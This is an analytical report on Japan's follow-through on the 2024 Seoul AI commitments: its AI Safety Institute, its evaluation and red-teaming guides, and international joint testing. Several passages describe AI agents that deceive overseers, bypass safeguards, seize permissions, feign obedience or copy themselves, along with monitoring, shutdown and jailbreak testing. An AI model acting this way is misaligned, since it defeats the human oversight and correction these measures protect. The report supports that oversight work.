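# Japan and the Seoul AI commitments of May 2024: what it endorsed and what followed

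## What Japan endorsed in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Japan endorsed three texts there. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) and its annex, the Statement of Intent, on cooperation in AI safety science. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). None of the three is a treaty, but they contain a few pledges specific enough for an outsider to check. Most of these concern testing the most capable AI models and the public institutes that governments were then setting up to do it. Japan had set up its institute, the Japan AI Safety Institute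 (J-AISI), three months before the summit.

### Bletchley, Hiroshima and the founding of J-AISI

The Seoul summit was the second in a series. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They called on developers to submit their frontier models, then the most capable general-purpose models, for safety testing. The United States and Britain used the summit to announce their own AI safety institutes, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, attended online, as the Prime Minister's Office recorded in *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

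Before these summits, Japan had already begun working on international governance for generative AI through the Hiroshima AI Process, which started in May 2023, when Japan chaired the G7. According to *AI Diplomacy*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the G7 leaders had a policy framework by December. Its two main parts were guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The code has 11 actions and is voluntary.

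J-AISI grew out of both strands. On 21 December 2023 Kishida told the government's AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, that Britain and the United States had created bodies for AI safety research and that Japan needed one too. It would study safety evaluation methods, draw up standards and work with foreign counterparts. Kishida wanted it running by about January 2024, according to the Cabinet Office minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

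The launch came on 14 February. The government placed the institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), its existing information-technology agency, and made Akiko Murakami its director. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), listed three provisional tasks:

- research on criteria and standards for AI safety evaluation
- study of the methods of such evaluation
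- collaboration with similar institutes abroad, the American and British ones above all

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One common form is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers or misusers to find weaknesses. The February task list gave J-AISI the job of studying how to run such tests, but not of running them on particular models, and it gave J-AISI no power over companies. In December, Digital Watch had reported in *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* that the planned functions included accrediting AI companies, but the February list included no such function.

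Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations jointly founded J-AISI, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). J-AISI carries out its studies based on policy and directives from the Cabinet Office and the ministries. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) show that by July 2026 twelve ministries and agencies were taking part and the secretariat was still inside IPA. The institute uses a broad idea of "AI safety" that includes fairness, privacy, security against attack and transparency. The ministers in Seoul also cared about these, but the risks they singled out as severe were much narrower.

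### Japan's part in the summit

Kishida could not join the leaders' session live and sent a video message. Most of it concerned the Hiroshima AI Process, which he called complementary to the Seoul summit. He also mentioned the AI Guidelines for Business, which his government had released the month before. He introduced J-AISI and promised to "work closely with our international partners towards establishing interoperable safety evaluation methodologies" (Kishida, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session, Video Message*).

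Shoji Nishida, parliamentary vice-minister at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, represented Japan in Seoul the next day. In the session on strengthening AI safety, he said that J-AISI would work with international partners to establish an interoperable standard for assessing AI risk, according to the ministry's account, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). He also attended a session on sustainability and resilience. People from J-AISI were also in Seoul, where they took part in the AI Global Forum, a parallel event, and held bilateral meetings with other institutes.

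The two promises differ slightly. Kishida spoke of working towards methodologies, while Nishida named J-AISI as the responsible body and a standard as the product. Neither set a date or explained "interoperable", which in this setting usually means that testers in one country can understand and reuse the results of testers in another. Nishida's version seems bolder, but it is available only in a ministry's paraphrase.

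 Kishida's wording is the safer one to hold Japan to.

### "Signed", "adopted" or "agreed"

Many accounts call the countries signatories. The UK government, in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, described the Declaration as "newly signed". The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) uses both "signed" and "agreed to". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs instead wrote, in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, that the leaders' texts "were issued" as outcome documents, and the Japanese communications ministry wrote that the ministers' statement "was adopted".

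The Japanese usage fits the documents better. They have no signature block, no clause on ratification or entry into force, no supervisory body and no penalty. The closest they come to a reporting duty is paragraph 2.5 of the Statement of Intent, where the leaders intend to "report progress", without saying to whom or when. A government that does nothing breaks no law and can lose only credibility, and only if somebody is keeping track.

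The countries that attended were also not exactly those that endorsed. Australia endorsed the Declaration but did not take part in the leaders' session; the foreign ministry notes that it participated "only in the outcome document". Chinese representatives joined the discussions in Seoul on 22 May, but China did not adopt the Ministerial Statement. The UK government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, confirmed both facts and looked forward to further engagement with China, but did not explain why China had not adopted the statement. CSIS reports that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so the leaders' texts were never really open to it.

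Japan endorsed the Declaration and the Statement of Intent along with the other G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. All ten countries also joined the Ministerial Statement, as did seventeen others: Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. So a small and mostly wealthy group announced the plan for a network of institutes, while a larger and much more varied group took on testing guidelines and risk thresholds.

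### Firm and soft wording

The Seoul Declaration has no enforcement, so its strength depends mostly on its verbs, which are mild. The leaders "recognize", "support", "call for", "advocate" and "aim". In paragraph 4 they support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes and "strive to promote cooperation" between them. In paragraph 3 they "continue to focus on supporting" the Hiroshima code of conduct. They also "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of voluntary promises from 16 companies. The only plain "we will" is in paragraph 7, where the leaders promise to include a wide range of stakeholders in conversations about AI governance, which seems hard for a government to fail at.

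The Statement of Intent has more substance and more escape routes. Paragraph 2.4 is a list of steps that the governments could take together:

- strengthening one another's capacity for research and testing
- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or building them jointly
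- setting up shared technical resources

The words "may include" qualify all of this. Sharing information about models is further qualified by "as appropriate", and exchanging evaluations by "where appropriate". The British press release of the same day dropped this caution and said that the work "will include" sharing information about models. A reader who knew only the release would expect far more than Japan had agreed to. Paragraph 3, on the network itself, expresses a "shared ambition".

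The firmest safety language is in the Ministerial Statement. In paragraph 1.6, the ministers say they "plan to" work through their institutes to share best practices and evaluation datasets and to collaborate on safety testing guidelines. The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies only the sharing. They add that testing methods need to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which is relevant to Japan, where people mostly use AI in Japanese.

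Paragraph W3 also uses the phrase "we plan to". The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify severe-risk thresholds, the levels at which a model's risk would be severe unless someone added safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The examples of severe risk in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 are a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

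In paragraph 1.2, the ministers "recognize our increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", meaning evaluations by someone other than the developer. The sentence covers only frontier models that were developed in the country concerned and could pose severe risks. A government with no developer of such models at home could do nothing without contradicting it. The sentence also does not cover foreign models, even those that a country's citizens use every day.

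The statement's strongest verb, "committed", does not appear in its safety section. The ministers are "committed" to widening access to AI resources for small firms and researchers (2.3), promoting AI education (3.2) and supporting advances in the technology (3.3). These commitments have no targets, so the stronger verb adds little. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit*, wrote that the statement "lacked specificity". That criticism is fair for most paragraphs, but less so for 1.6 and W3.

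### Six pledges to check

Six pledges are specific enough to compare with what Japan later did:

1. Create or expand AI safety institutes (Declaration, paragraph 4).
2. Build an international network for AI safety science (Statement of Intent, paragraph 3).
3. Share evaluation datasets and collaborate on safety testing guidelines, with regard to language and culture (Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.6).
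4. Promote external evaluation of potentially dangerous frontier models developed at home (Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2).
5. Work on severe-risk thresholds, with proposals before the Paris summit (Ministerial Statement, paragraph W3).
6. Support the putting into practice of the Hiroshima code of conduct (Declaration, paragraph 3).

Some of these can only loosely be called pledges, because their verbs are weak. The items also differed in how much they required of Japan. Japan had already created an institute, so it only had to expand that institute. The network needed other governments to act, which they did, and it first met in November 2024. The work on guidelines and datasets was among J-AISI's tasks and is the fairest test of the institute itself. Support for the Hiroshima code was the easiest promise for Japan to make, because the code was largely its own diplomatic achievement.

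### What became of the Hiroshima pledge

Japan's main instrument was the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that endorse the spirit of the process. Kishida had launched it at a meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) earlier in May 2024, and in the video message to Seoul he said it had 49 member countries and regions. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and one region as of October 2025. By March 2026 the total was 66, about a third more than in May 2024.

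That month Japan hosted the group's second in-person meeting in Tokyo, with delegations from 34 members. They agreed an action plan of voluntary measures for the coming year, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The Partners' Community, a companion body for companies and other organisations, had 38 members by then. All this is evidence of steady diplomatic work but only weak evidence that developers follow the code, since a government can endorse the spirit of the process without any company in its territory changing anything.

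Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring voluntary adoption of the code. The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer questions based on the code's 11 actions, on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

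On 28 May 2026 the OECD released a simpler second version, designed with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations promised to report under it, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November 2026 the OECD's public table held 35 reports from that year, bringing the total to 60 from about 44 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had filed in both rounds. No organisation from China had filed.

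Japanese companies make up a large share of the table:

| | Reports in the first round (2025) | Reports in 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 25 | 35 |
| Japanese organisations | 9 | 8 |
| Japanese, in both rounds | Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten | the same six |
| Japanese, in one round only | ABEJA, Preferred Networks, SoftBank | Cognisant, Ubie |

Eleven Japanese organisations have therefore reported at least once, a quarter of those in the table. The number per round has not grown, although the total has. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA all promised in May 2026 to use the new version, but none had a 2026 report in the table six months later. They may still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

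Read narrowly, the Declaration committed Japan to supporting the code's use, and Japan has kept that pledge with meetings, members and a good turnout of its own companies. Anyone can now compare how NEC or Fujitsu describes its handling of AI risk with OpenAI's description. But the reports are limited evidence about safety. The OECD does not review or verify them before publication, which leaves their accuracy to the companies, and it warns that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code.

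## Japan's guides and tools for testing AI safety

In Seoul, the ministers planned to collaborate on safety testing guidelines. About four months later, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* on 18 September 2024 and its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* on 25 September. The evaluation guide covers what to test, and the red teaming guide covers one way to test it. Both are voluntary and intended mainly for companies that build AI systems or provide them to others.

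Both draw on the AI Guidelines for Business, the government's general advice to companies on managing AI. These guidelines contain ten principles, including privacy and fair competition. The communications and economy ministries updated the guidelines in April 2025 and March 2026. J-AISI helps run the study group that prepares the changes, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

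### What companies should evaluate

J-AISI bases its broad concept of AI safety on six of the ten principles: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. Within this list, "safety" has its everyday meaning of avoiding harm to people, property or the environment.

J-AISI drew on these six elements, and on American, British and Singaporean publications, to derive ten "evaluation perspectives", each with examples of risks and test questions. The table follows the revised edition of the institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). The examples in the right-hand column are not J-AISI's. They concern a hypothetical appliance maker whose Japanese-language customer-service chatbot searches company documents before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation).

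| Perspective | Question for the evaluator | Illustration: the appliance maker's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | Does the system hold back offensive language and information useful for crime or weapons? | Does it stay polite when a customer is abusive? |
| Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | Are the answers accurate, and do users know they come from a machine? | Do its answers on repairs match the warranty? |
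| Fairness and inclusion | Is the output free of harmful bias and easy to read? | Do customers of any age or nationality get the same refund terms? |
| Addressing high-risk use and unintended use | Does the system avoid harm, even outside its intended purpose? | What does it answer when someone asks for medical advice? |
| Privacy protection | Does personal information stay private? | Does it refuse to give out another customer's address? |
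| Ensuring security | Can the system withstand attacks and configuration mistakes? | Can it open only the documents meant for customers? |
| Explainability | Can users see the basis for an answer? | Does it show which manual it used? |
| Robustness | Is the output stable when the input is repeated, reworded or garbled? | Does it recognise a word in any of the Japanese scripts? |
| Data quality | Is the data accurate, balanced and traceable? | Has the company removed old price lists? |
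| Verifiability | Can someone check later how the system was built and what it did? | Do the logs show where a wrong answer came from? |

All ten apply to this chatbot, but privacy and security probably matter most, because it may have access to documents that customers should never see. J-AISI's example items for this kind of system cover access rights to the searched documents, whether the search results fit the question, and whether the answer fits the search results.

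Many items in the guide don't define a passing result. For example, J-AISI says evaluators should measure how toxic the output is and check that the score shows no problem, but it doesn't say what score would be a problem. This makes sense in a guide for many kinds of system, but it lets two companies follow the guide and accept very different levels of risk.

In J-AISI's guide, the main evaluators are the managers in charge of developing or providing the system. The guide also addresses the executives above them, who have to find the staff and money. J-AISI expects companies to do most evaluations themselves, although it recommends bringing in experts who aren't directly involved with the system. It describes third-party evaluation as a useful complement that is still spreading in Japan. So the guide mostly supports self-assessment and does little to support the external evaluations that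 the ministers also mentioned in Seoul.

Evaluation should continue throughout a system's life. During development, the evaluator examines the training data and then the language model. Once a company has built the model into a product, the evaluator examines the whole system, and does so again while people are using it. In the example, the model's developer would handle the early checks and the appliance maker the later ones. J-AISI also recommends reviewing the company's policies, staff training and documents, since a good test result may not last long in a badly run organisation.

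### How red teaming works

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (revised edition, 2025) is more of a manual. The red team it describes includes people who plan and carry out the attacks, an expert on AI systems and experts from the relevant business area. The manager responsible for the system provides a test environment and later has to fix what the team finds, but should let the attackers work independently. Senior management oversees the exercise. A company without the necessary skills can hire an outside firm under a contract that protects confidential information.

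The work has 15 steps in three stages:

- Planning and preparation (steps 1 to 5): management approves the exercise, and the company assigns money and people. The team then writes a plan, prepares the test environment and confirms whom to alert if something goes wrong.
- Attack (steps 6 to 10): the team works out what could go wrong, turns this into attack scenarios, carries them out and keeps records.
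- Reporting and improvement (steps 11 to 15): the team analyses the results, has the people concerned review a draft report and delivers the final version. The company then makes improvements, follows up on them and repeats the red teaming if necessary.

Planners have to decide how much the testers should know in advance. In black-box testing, the testers know nothing about the inside of the system, much like an outside attacker. In white-box testing, they know the design and can check the defences more thoroughly. Planners also have to decide where to test, since attacks on the live system can disrupt the service, while a copy may behave differently.

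The first exercise should normally take place before release. J-AISI recommends further rounds when new threats appear or the company changes the system, for example by updating the model or its standing instructions.

Suppose the appliance maker rents its language model from another firm. The team can test the model only from outside, but it can inspect the company's own document search. The team works on a copy of the system filled with invented customer records. The main risk scenarios are that a customer obtains somebody else's repair history or an internal document.

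If the chatbot then reveals an internal discount policy, the report would describe the scenario and the result, link the result to the security perspective and estimate the damage to the business. It would also give the cause, perhaps a folder with the wrong access settings. The improvement plan would name a person to correct the settings and a date for a new test.

### Revisions for images and AI agents

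J-AISI issued version 1.10 of both guides at the end of March 2025. For the red teaming guide, it red-teamed a prototype system that searches documents, then used the results to write a detailed annex and, in Japanese only, a set of sample documents. For the evaluation guide, it reviewed research on models that handle images as well as text and added 14 example items, six of them on robustness. One new item covers a text and a picture that each look harmless alone but are disturbing together.

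Version 1.20 of the evaluation guide, released on 7 July 2026, was the first to cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. To prepare it, J-AISI collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents. J-AISI then marked seven of the ten existing perspectives as relevant to agents and added an eleventh, "observation and control".

The reasoning behind the new perspective is that a company cannot foresee everything an agent will do. Limits on its permissions are necessary, but some problems will get past them, so the company must also be able to watch the agent and stop it. Among the example items J-AISI lists are these:

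- The agent has access only to the information and tools it needs.
- The company keeps a record of the components the agent calls and can detect when it drifts from the user's goal.
- A person can step in when something goes wrong during a high-risk task, such as deleting files or gaining higher permissions.

J-AISI recommends testing the stop function in conditions close to real use. If the appliance maker let its chatbot issue refunds, for example, it would need to check that an employee could halt a run of mistaken payments. J-AISI also addresses the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which can help explain a failure. It acknowledges a safety argument against storing this reasoning, but suggests that companies that do store it could encrypt it and open it only after an incident.

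In August 2026, J-AISI's page for the evaluation guide offered version 1.20 only in Japanese, and the page for the red teaming guide listed no revision after version 1.10. Companies therefore had new advice on what to check in an AI agent, but the red teaming guide had no matching update on how to attack one in a test.

### The evaluation environment and its users

The guides alone were hard to use because companies had to turn general questions into specific test items and data before testing anything. J-AISI acknowledges that this took expertise and trial and error, which was holding back the spread of evaluation. In September 2025 it released a free, open-source tool, which it calls an AI safety evaluation environment, with datasets based on the two guides. Companies can run it as it is or adapt the code and data to their own products.

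The tool does not replace human testers. J-AISI explains in its evaluation guide that software can automatically check that certain harmful phrases do not appear, or use one language model to judge the output of another. Because covering every perspective this way is difficult, J-AISI advises companies to combine tools with other methods such as red teaming.

In October 2025 J-AISI set up a task force with about ten companies to collect feedback on the tool. The companies compared it with the problems they faced in their own AI businesses and found both matches and mismatches. In its account, J-AISI does not name the mismatches and says only that the task force identified issues and possible improvements as a basis for detailed proposals from the 2026 financial year onward. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the results in February 2026.

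A separate project, also begun in October 2025, is meant to produce shared safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that make results comparable. In its first months, subcommittees worked on design and sample data.

The economy ministry (METI) set out larger plans in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a January work plan with a schedule running to March 2027. The targets are one guide and one testing tool for the newest AI systems, including agents, as well as three published datasets and a program for evaluating AI. METI also wants a scheme for certifying AI systems, which would need agreed pass marks that the present guides lack.

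More than 30 organisations joined J-AISI's working group on practical demonstrations, which has subgroups for healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment. Ubie, a health-technology company that also reported under the Hiroshima code in 2026, helped write an evaluation guide for healthcare, according to the Japanese digital health alliance JaDHA (2026). The robotics subgroup completed its own guide on 23 July 2026.

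But attendance and co-authorship are weak evidence that companies use the guides, since a company can help write one without ever running a test from it. Better evidence would be published test results, or a product that a company changed or delayed because of test results. J-AISI's own red teaming exercise shows that the method can work in practice, but not that Japanese companies have adopted it.

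### Collaboration with other countries

Paragraph 1.6 of the Ministerial Statement was about collaborating on guidelines as well as writing them. The clearest documented example is a pair of "crosswalks", which show how Japan's AI Guidelines for Business correspond to the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute. They help a company familiar with one document find its way around the other. According to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute, the comparison of terminology dates from 30 April 2024 and the comparison of contents from 18 September 2024.

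The first crosswalk was therefore finished before the Seoul summit, so only the second can count as follow-through. Both deal with general risk management and include little about how to run a test. J-AISI has since worked on a standard procedure for making such comparisons and planned to describe it in a discussion paper in March 2026.

For testing itself, a chart in J-AISI's summary of the evaluation guide is more useful. It links the guide's ten original perspectives to five foreign documents: two from the United States, two from Singapore and the interim international scientific report on advanced AI, prepared by experts for the Seoul summit. The chart makes the Japanese guide easier to compare with foreign ones, but it is weaker evidence of collaboration than tests run jointly with other countries, because J-AISI could draw it up without any foreign institute's help.

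The ministers also wanted testing methods to take account of language and culture, and J-AISI does this in a few places. One robustness item covers variant spellings, which are common in Japanese because writers can often choose between scripts. In another, a user shows the system a picture of one country's custom and wrongly attributes it to a different country. J-AISI also advises companies to consider red teamers from varied cultural backgrounds for services with a wide reach. These details are useful, but they are not a method for testing across languages.

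### The severe risks named in Seoul

The guides fit the pledge on testing guidelines well, but they address the ministers' most serious worries less well. In both version 1.10 and version 1.20, chemical and biological weapons appear in only one example item, under toxic output. In that item, the evaluator enters test data and checks that the system leaves out or refuses to give information usable for chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism.

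This tests whether the model refuses. It does not measure how much the underlying model could help a would-be attacker if the safeguards failed, which is much closer to the danger in paragraph 1.3. METI's list of planned benchmark categories includes bias, false information, data leaks and security, but does not mention chemical or biological weapons.

Part of the reason is the scope of the guides. In version 1.10, J-AISI concentrated on direct effects on the people who use a system, but a weapons attack would mostly harm people who had never used it. J-AISI left wider effects on society for later because experts in Japan and abroad were still discussing how to evaluate them. According to its status report, it published a separate study of AI's effects on society in October 2025, but as background for designing evaluations rather than as a set of tests.

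Version 1.20 clearly improves on version 1.10 in covering evasion of human oversight. J-AISI now lists agents that bypass safeguards, seize permissions, give deliberately false answers, multiply out of control or pretend to be obedient to get around a safety mechanism. These are very close to the examples in paragraph 1.4, and version 1.10 had no comparable treatment of them.

The test items are narrower than the list of risks. They mostly check whether a company can notice an agent's misbehaviour and stop it. For agents that multiply, the closest item is a record of how many are running and what each has done. No item measures whether a model can copy itself or deceive its overseers when it has the chance.

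That is a reasonable limit in a guide for ordinary businesses. An appliance maker needs to know that it can switch off its own agent, but it cannot investigate the dangerous abilities of a frontier model it rents from abroad. That work falls to the model's developer, or to a public institute with access to the model and the experts to test it.

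## International cooperation after Seoul: the network, joint tests and later declarations

In Seoul, the leaders announced a shared ambition to link their public institutes that test advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and J-AISI has belonged to it from the start.

### The Network and its new name

The United States led the launch of the Network. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute list ten members in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is almost the same group that endorsed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy, both EU members, endorsed it but have no seat of their own. Kenya has a seat but endorsed only the Ministerial Statement.

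The Network held five meetings in its first 16 months, according to the status report that the Japan AI Safety Institute published in March 2026:

| Date | Place | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | The Network begins work |
| February 2025 | Paris | Members start sharing methods, mainly through joint tests |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Reports on the second and third joint testing exercises |
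| December 2025 | San Diego | Agreement on a new name |
| February 2026 | India | A document on consensus and open questions in AI evaluation |

By July 2026 Britain was coordinating the Network. The United States had given up the leading role but was still a member.

The new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, omits the word "safety", which two of the most important members had already dropped from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening J-AISI, describes these as changes of substance. Britain shifted its focus towards the use of AI in crime and in cyber or chemical attacks, and the United States towards competitiveness and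 national security.

J-AISI reports the decision to rename the Network without giving a reason. The change may be part of the same retreat from "safety", but the new name also describes what the members were already doing, since their joint tests had been about methods of measurement from the beginning. A name based on methods may also suit members who disagree about which risks matter most. J-AISI has kept "Safety" in its own name.

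The document from the India meeting shows that some of the agreement was still basic. J-AISI singles out the consensus that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. The purpose affects how a test is designed. A company deciding whether its chatbot is ready for customers needs different questions from a government trying to find out whether a new model could help an attacker. At the same gathering, the heads of the institutes discussed how the Network should operate in future.

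### What the institutes tested together

In the first joint testing exercise, a small pilot in November 2024, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how differences in method affected the results.

The second exercise is the most relevant to Japan because it dealt with language. Singapore's institute led it, and every member of the Network except the United States took part. They tested two open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five subjects:

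- privacy
- violent crime
- non-violent crime
- intellectual property
- resistance to jailbreaking, which is the use of specially written prompts to get around a model's safeguards

Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic grader varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants concluded that future tests needed translations adapted to the local culture, better-tested instructions for the automatic grader and clearer guidelines for the human graders.

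The finding about graders matters for a country like Japan because testers who rely on automatic grading alone cannot tell why a model appears safer in English than in Japanese. The model may really behave differently in the two languages, or the grader may be worse at judging Japanese. J-AISI's evaluation guide allows a language model to act as judge, so Japanese companies face the same problem when they test their products.

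This exercise is also the best evidence that what the ministers said in Seoul about cultural and linguistic diversity led to action. Several governments tried out a common method in ten languages, whereas J-AISI's guides mention language in a few test items. But like the guides, the exercise covered safeguards, not the most dangerous abilities of the most capable models.

The third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. The same nine members took part, with Singapore leading the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading those on cybersecurity. They used both open and closed models and took their tasks from public benchmarks. Because testing agents was so new, the participants concentrated more on problems with the tests themselves than on which agents were safe.

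### What Japan contributed

Japan's Cabinet Office, in its April 2026 plan, lists J-AISI's leadership of the Network's joint testing track among the institute's main achievements, but the record of the exercises supports a more modest claim. Singapore led the second exercise and half of the third, Britain led the other half, and Singapore's institute published the detailed reports on both exercises. Japan was prominent in the second, since Singapore's government announced the first results in February 2025 as a joint report with Japan.

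The Cabinet Office does not explain "leading a track", which may mean organising the members' discussions rather than running the tests. On another slide in the same plan, it says that J-AISI has been unable to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, which would be hard to reconcile with technical leadership. On this evidence, Japan was an active partner in the exercises and perhaps a joint organiser, but not their leader.

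Japan has a stronger case on sharing data. The National Institute of Informatics, one of J-AISI's partner organisations, built a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer and more appropriate. J-AISI then supplied it to other countries under its own name. The Cabinet Office cites this as an example of J-AISI's dependence on others' research. But Japan had promised in Seoul to share evaluation datasets, so for that pledge it hardly matters which Japanese body built this one.

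J-AISI also presented its evaluation tool to the other institutes and took part in several related activities:

- In January 2026 it held the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI with the Cabinet Office, where participants discussed the work of institutes in different countries.
- The same month it joined a red teaming challenge in Singapore and invited Japanese security companies to come along.
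- It helped run a training programme with a cybersecurity centre set up by Japan and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

These activities spread knowledge, but it's hard to tell how much they changed anyone's testing. Japan also seems not to have settled what it wanted from the cooperation. One comment during consultations on the April plan was that there was no forum for working out Japan's position in international coordination. The plan proposes sharing more good practice within the Network, exchanging information about AI incidents and giving emerging economies technical help.

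### The missing thresholds

The pledge on severe-risk thresholds is easier to check than most of the other pledges because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. The ministers do not appear to have produced any shared proposals by then, and the statement governments issued in Paris contained no thresholds.

The joint exercises helped measure what models can do but did not set thresholds. If a test showed that a model could guide a beginner through half the steps of making a dangerous pathogen, governments would still have to decide whether that was too much and, if so, what the developer must do.

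In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the 16 companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for their own models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra legal duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That figure measures the scale of the training, not how much the model could help someone build a weapon. Neither the companies' thresholds nor the EU's figure is the shared set of thresholds that the ministers had in mind.

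Two international declarations in the autumn of 2026 addressed closely related issues. The first was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Office of the President of Finland on 21 September. Its signatories want UN members to explore a new international institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they do not say what those thresholds should be.

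The second was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They were particularly concerned about cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, much the same dangers that the ministers had described in Seoul. Two and a half years after Seoul, there were still "no shared risk limits", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), though the promised framework might eventually include thresholds.

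Japan could not have agreed shared thresholds alone, so it is only partly responsible for this failure, but it could have published its own proposal. The Cabinet Office's roadmap for J-AISI, which runs to the 2028 financial year, includes evaluations related to making chemical and biological weapons but no step for defining an unacceptable result. Such evaluations would at least give Japan better evidence for a discussion of thresholds.

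### Japan and the later declarations

Japan also took part in the summits that followed Seoul. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit's statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. A year later, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced in a video message to the summit in India that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group would meet in Tokyo in March, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026). J-AISI attended in person and spoke at the main summit.

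Japan was not among the original signatories of the September 2026 call. The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included only half of the Network's members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission. Britain, France, South Korea and the United States were not original signatories either. The call remained open to other leaders, so Japan's absence on the first day is weak evidence that it opposed the call.

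In October Japan took part in an online meeting of G7 digital ministers that discussed AI security. The meeting produced a chair's statement on the safety of frontier AI, with a high-level group of experts as one option, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The other governments do not sign a chair's statement, so it is weaker evidence of Japan's position than a joint declaration would be.

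Takaichi joined the French meeting online on 9 November. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said that advanced AI was creating new security problems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to cooperate because the effects crossed borders. It is hard to establish whether Japan also signed the Paris Call, because two governments published different lists.

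The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists the same six countries plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to the Dutch page, all nine signed on 9 November.

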